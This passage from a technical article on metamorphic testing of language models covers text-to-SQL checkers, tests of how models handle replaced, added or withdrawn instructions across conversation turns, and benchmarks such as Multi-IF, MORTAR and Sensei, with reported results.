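Between 9% and 52% of the reports were therefore false alarms. The tool still did better than a GPT-5.1 judge that read each question and query without running anything. For GPT-4o's queries on Spider, the judge found 37% of the errors with a precision of 72%. Asking the model the same question repeatedly and looking for disagreement worked worst there, finding 8% of the errors, because a model tends to write nearly the same query each time.

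The high threshold limits false alarms. When Lin and colleagues reported a query as wrong after a single violated relation, recall for GPT-4o on BIRD rose from 69% to 87%, but precision fell from 70% to 49%. A violation shows only that two results are inconsistent, and the error may be in the query for the rewritten question. In a sample of the tool's mistakes, Lin and colleagues traced false alarms to errors made in generating the variants, especially when the rewriting was complex.

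They also replaced the targeted rules with ten ordinary paraphrases of each question. For GPT-4o, recall fell from 56% to 45% on Spider and from 69% to 54% on BIRD. The change removed both the subset and superset relations and the matching of rules to likely errors, so it doesn't show how much those relations contribute on their own.

MRSQLGen is explicitly metamorphic, and some of its relations require the result to change when the request does. But it is designed to judge the original query, and its published scores pool all the relations into one vote, so they don't measure how often a model handled an added condition correctly. A tester could calculate that rate from the same kind of data by scoring the subset and superset relations separately and adding the opposite question to catch models that ignore the condition. *Hallucination Detection for LLM-based Text-to-SQL Generation via Two-Stage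 Metamorphic Testing* (2025) describes another tool, SQLHD, that could supply suitable changes, because some of its eight first-stage relations alter the comparative words or the entities in a question.

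## Changing the instruction in a follow-up turn

Users often change an instruction after reading the answer. For example, a user might ask for a summary, decide that a table would be easier to use, and type "Now as a table" in the same conversation. When a test includes such a turn, the follow-up input consists of the first request, the model's first answer and the new message.

### The procedure

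With the council minutes, the tester needs three runs:

1. Send the minutes with "Summarise the minutes in one paragraph" and save the answer.
2. Send "Now as a table" in the same conversation and save the second answer.
3. Open a fresh session and send the minutes with the edited prompt, "Summarise the minutes as a table".

Comparing the first two answers shows whether the follow-up turn worked. The third run gives the final instruction at once, so comparing it with the second shows what difference the conversation made:

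| Table in the follow-up turn? | Table in the fresh session? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model follows the instruction either way |
| No | Yes | Something in the conversation gets in the way |
| Yes | No | The first answer helps, perhaps because the model only has to convert it |
| No | No | The model cannot make the table or ignores the request |

One document can land in any row by chance, so the tester should compare rates over many documents.

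Suppose the first turn asks for a paragraph and the follow-up asks for a table. The model can copy facts from its first answer, and the user probably expects the table to contain the same facts as the paragraph. The tester can therefore enforce this match more strictly than when comparing answers from two fresh sessions, where the model may reasonably pick different details.

But a model can also copy errors from its first answer, and comparing the two answers misses any error they share. If the paragraph gives the wrong month, a table copied from it will repeat the mistake, whereas two summaries written separately would sometimes disagree.

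Copying can also spoil a change of viewpoint. For example, the record of a dispute might say that a landlord kept part of a deposit because of a stained carpet, but had privately planned to replace the carpet anyway. The user asks for the landlord's account, then types "Now from the tenant's side". The tenant could not have known about the plan, but the model may carry it over from the first account. The fresh session shows how often the model makes this mistake without having written the landlord's account first.

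#### Finding the cause of a failure

If only the follow-up turn fails, the model may be clinging to its first answer, as in Ni's experiment with earlier wrong answers. It may also have lost track of the original request, or it may still be following the old instruction. Two more runs help to separate these causes:

| Run | First answer visible | Old instruction visible | New request complete |
|---|---|---|---|
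| Same conversation: "Now as a table" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same conversation: "Summarise the minutes as a table" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fresh session with the minutes and the first answer: "Turn this summary into a table" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fresh session with the minutes: "Summarise the minutes as a table" | No | No | Yes |

If stating the request in full fixes the failure, the short message probably caused it. If the model succeeds only when the old instruction is absent, the conflict between the two instructions is the more likely cause. If the model still fails when the first answer is pasted into a fresh session, that answer may be the cause.

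If the first answer is already a table, a follow-up turn that asks for a table has nothing to change. The tester can exclude that document, but must also exclude it from the fresh session so that both rates cover the same documents. To measure how much the second answer varies when the first stays the same, the tester can save one first answer and continue from it several times.

### Replacement, addition and withdrawal

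The tester has to decide what the later message means before writing the prompt for the fresh session. Suppose the first request is "Summarise the minutes in one paragraph of at most 100 words", and the second is "Now as a table". The table replaces the paragraph, but a reasonable user could mean either to keep the 100-word limit or to drop it.

Let K be the set of constraints that apply before the new message, c an old constraint and c′ a new one. The new message can change the set in three ways:

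- addition: K′ = K ∪ {c′}, so everything old still applies;
- replacement: K′ = (K \ {c}) ∪ {c′}, so c′ takes the place of c;
- withdrawal: K′ = K \ {c}, so c no longer applies and nothing takes its place.

The second answer has to meet every constraint in K′. Some examples are clearer than others:

| First instruction | Later message | Type of change | Required answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In one paragraph" | "Mention the cost" | Addition | One paragraph that mentions the cost |
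| "In one paragraph" | "Now as a table" | Replacement | A table |
| "At most 100 words" | "You can use up to 300 words" | Replacement | At most 300 words |
| "At most 100 words" | "Forget the word limit" | Withdrawal | Any length |
| "From the landlord's side" | "Now from the tenant's side" | Probably replacement | The tenant's account, or perhaps both accounts |

A later instruction can replace an earlier one even when an answer could satisfy both. In the example with 300 words, a 90-word summary satisfies both limits, but the user has plainly lifted the old one.

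The tester can remove the ambiguity by writing "Replace the paragraph with a table, but keep the 100-word limit", though few users are so explicit. To keep the wording natural, the tester can ask several people, before running the model, which earlier instructions still apply in each conversation, and keep the cases on which they agree. For the remaining cases, the test can require only what all the readings have in common, which in the example is a table of any length.

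Settling this before seeing the answers prevents the tester from excusing a 130-word table from one model and failing the same table from another. Running both the natural and the explicit wording is also informative, because a model that passes only with the explicit wording can do the task but interprets the natural wording differently from most people.

When the user withdraws an instruction, there is no new property to check, so the test must compare the outputs with those from fresh sessions that never had the instruction. For example, a short summary is still acceptable after the user withdraws a word limit. But if summaries average 180 words in fresh sessions without a limit and 95 words after the user withdraws one, the old limit probably still influences the model.

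### One request spread over several turns

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) measured how much models' performance drops when they receive the same information over several turns instead of all at once. They split complete requests into pieces. For example, an arithmetic problem became the question "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and four facts, including how many snowballs he makes per hour. GPT-4o mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

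The experiment used 600 requests for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. Each of 15 models received every request ten times in each of three forms: the original request in one message, the request split into pieces and listed in one message, and the same pieces spread over several turns. The list in one message has the same role as the fresh session in the procedure above.

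Models averaged 95.1% of their original score with the joined list, so the splitting lost little information. Scores fell by an average of 39% when the pieces were spread over several turns. The fall was similar for weak and strong models, and the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and Hayashi compared good runs (the 90th percentile of the ten scores for a request) with bad runs (the 10th percentile). Good runs became only 16% worse on average, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Setting GPT-4o's randomness to zero cut this gap from 17.8 to 2.8 points for a request in one message, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 over several turns. A tester therefore needs more repeated runs for follow-up turns than for single prompts.

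A smaller experiment, on four of the six tasks, tried repeating what the user had said:

| How the model receives the request | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original request in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Joined list in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then a last message with the whole list | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One new piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |

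GPT-4o scored 14 points lower when the last message repeated the whole list than when it received the list alone, so restating everything did not undo the harm from the earlier conversation. According to Laban and Hayashi, models tend to attempt a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely too heavily on that answer.

Tests that split a request across several messages give only indirect evidence about changed instructions, because the later messages add information without replacing any, and the first message leaves out facts that the model needs. "Summarise the minutes in one paragraph" is a complete request, so the first answer need not contain wrong guesses. The loss in performance could be smaller when a user then asks for a table, or larger when the new instruction contradicts the old one.

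### Multi-IF and later benchmarks

*Multi-IF* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested how models of that year handled added instructions, using a benchmark built from IFEval. The benchmark has 4,501 three-turn conversations in eight languages. Each turn after the first adds an instruction that a program can check, such as writing the entire response in capital letters, and the earlier instructions still apply.

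The score for each turn averages IFEval's four scores, with the conversation so far in place of the single prompt. These are some of the averages over all languages:

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 87.7% | 78.3% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.4% | 78.2% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 72.4% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83.7% | 71.5% | 60.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.7% | 70.5% | 63.4% |
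| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.8% | 62.4% | 54.0% |

All 14 models tested in Multi-IF did worse with each turn. Some of this decline comes from the growing number of instructions, because two of the four scores require the model to have met every instruction so far. *When Instructions Multiply* reports a decline as instructions accumulate, both within a single message and across turns. Multi-IF did not test the models with all the instructions in one fresh prompt, so its scores do not show how much of the decline is due to the conversation.

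Two of its other measures track individual instructions across turns. The forgetting ratio is the share of instructions that the model followed in one turn and broke in a later one. The correction ratio is the share of broken instructions that the model followed later, and it was highest for o1-preview and o1-mini, at about 25%. A tester could use the forgetting ratio to check that a new instruction leaves unrelated ones intact. For example, if the user first bans commas and then asks for capitals, the new response should still contain no commas. People seem to manage this well, since human raters followed 94% of the instructions on average in *MMMT-IF* (2024), a similar benchmark that includes images.

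However, Multi-IF only tests adding instructions, not replacing them. He et al. used a language model and then human reviewers to remove conversations with conflicting instructions, such as a request for a short summary followed by a request for at least 800 words. A test of replacement needs these conversations. In this example, it would check that the last answer has at least 800 words and ignore the earlier request for a short summary.

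Other benchmarks come closer to testing revision. According to Scale Labs, MultiChallenge has separate categories for retaining instructions from the first turn and for "reliable versioned editing". The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) reports that most models did much worse over several turns than in one on the MT-Eval benchmark, as errors built up and the relevant text got further away.

It is unclear whether recent models have closed the gap. The newest models in the experiments by Laban and Hayashi date from 2025, and those in Multi-IF from 2024. Researchers have continued to build tests of this ability, including *One Battle After Another* (2025), whose benchmark evolves, and *ComplexIF* (2026), which combines several turns with several constraints. Their continued interest suggests that the problem persists, but it does not show how well current models handle a replaced or withdrawn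 instruction. The 2026 result for Qwen3-VL-32B, which almost stopped following format constraints in the system message when the user contradicted them, concerns a conflict between a developer and a user. But when the same user changes their mind, the model should normally follow the later message.

### MORTAR

Guo, Aleti and colleagues (2024), in *MORTAR*, applied metamorphic testing to whole conversations. The source input is a series of questions about a story, and the follow-up input is an altered series. MORTAR makes five kinds of change:

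- shuffle the questions;
- remove 30% of them;
- repeat 20% of them at random places;
- remove some and shuffle the rest;
- repeat some and shuffle them all.

Such changes can alter the meaning of a question. After "When did Kyle die?", the question "How?" asks about a death, but after "Did the movie break any records?" it asks about a film. MORTAR therefore checks whether each question still has the context it needs. It looks for this information in the question itself, in the earlier part of the conversation and in the story. The result determines which relations apply:

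| Relation | Requirement |
|---|---|
| MR1 | With enough context, the answer resembles the expected one |
| MR2 | Without enough context, the answer differs from the expected one |
| MR3 | All answers to a question with enough context resemble one another |
| MR4 | Answers with enough context differ from answers without it |

MORTAR compares answers by a similarity score, with a threshold of 0.6, rather than using a language model as a judge. It does use a language model to prepare the tests, by extracting the people, things and relationships that each question depends on. This step failed for 97 of the 500 conversations.

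MORTAR also relies partly on an answer key. As Guo and colleagues define them, MR1 and MR2 compare the model's answer with the dataset's answer, and MR1 accounted for 80% of the reported violations. Only MR3 and MR4 compare the model's outputs with one another.

#### Results

Guo and colleagues tested six open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The violation rate, meaning the share of checks that found a violation, ranged from 35% for Gemma 2 9B to 87% for Qwen2 0.5B. They say MORTAR found over 150% more faults than four of METAL's relations, which alter the wording of single questions. But MORTAR made about 150% more checks, 36,908 against 14,665, from a similar number of questions. The average violation rate was almost the same, at 62% for MORTAR and 61% for METAL.

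A manual check of 100 reports from each tool gives better evidence for MORTAR. People judged 70.5% of its reports to be real faults, compared with 45.5% of METAL's. Many false alarms occurred because a correct answer was longer than expected. For instance, "Yes they did" scored too low on similarity to "Yes". Others came from very short questions such as "How?". In the example above, the question about Kyle appeared earlier in the shuffled conversation, so MORTAR wrongly treated "How?" as still having the same context.

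#### Bearing on changed instructions

MR2 and MR4 are the relevant relations because they require a different answer, but together they account for under 1% of the checks. On average, the models violated MR2 in about 5% of its checks and MR4 in about 72%. The definitions may explain much of this difference. A model that gives the same wrong answer with and without the context satisfies MR2 but violates MR4. An MR4 check also fails if any answer from the first group resembles any answer from the second.

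Neither relation tests control by instruction, because the user's question stays the same and only the conversation around it changes. A tester could apply MORTAR's changes to instructions instead. Suppose the user asks for a paragraph, then types "Now as a list" and finally "Now as a table":

| Change to the conversation | Requirement for the last answer |
|---|---|
| Remove "Now as a list" | Same format and facts as before |
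| Repeat "Now as a table" | Same format and facts as before |
| Swap "Now as a list" and "Now as a table" | A list instead of a table, with the same facts |

Removing the request for a list tests whether the model stops following an instruction once the user has replaced it, since the old instruction should not affect the response. Swapping the requests detects a model that ignores every message after the first, because such a model would return a paragraph both times.

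### Sensei

Zheng and colleagues place MORTAR alongside Sensei, a tool in which a language model simulates a chatbot's user. *User simulator for chatbot testing*, Sensei's page on the Python package site PyPI, explains that the tester writes a profile with the user's role, goals and manner of speaking. In the example profile, the user orders a pizza, and the size, toppings and drinks vary between conversations. The simulator can try all nine combinations of one to three cans and three kinds of drink.

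The profile also lists the data to extract from each finished conversation, such as the price and the delivery time. A separate folder holds the tester's rules for metamorphic testing. Extracted data make relations over conversations easy to state. For example, if two orders differ only in the number of cans, n and n′, and P is the price, a tester could require that

if n′ > n, then P(n′) > P(n).

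This relation is directional and changes what the user asks for, so a chatbot that ignores the number of cans violates it. Testers also don't have to compare the wording of two long conversations, which would differ even if both orders were correct.

One of Sensei's conversation styles is "change your mind", in which the simulated user eventually revises a detail such as a topping or an appointment date. A tester could compare this with a conversation in which the user wants the final topping from the start:

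P(mushrooms, then pepperoni instead) = P(pepperoni).

If the chatbot charges for both toppings, it has treated a replacement as an addition. The two orders could have the same price by coincidence, so the tester should also compare their toppings.

The simulated user is another source of error. By default, Sensei uses GPT-4o with fairly high randomness, so two conversations with the same goals will differ in wording. The simulated user might also say only "Actually, pepperoni", which leaves it unclear whether the mushrooms should stay. Laban and Hayashi inspected several hundred of their own simulated conversations and found errors by the simulator or the scoring components in under 5%, but their simulated user only had to reveal facts from a list. For a strict comparison, the tester should write the user's messages in advance and change only one of them.
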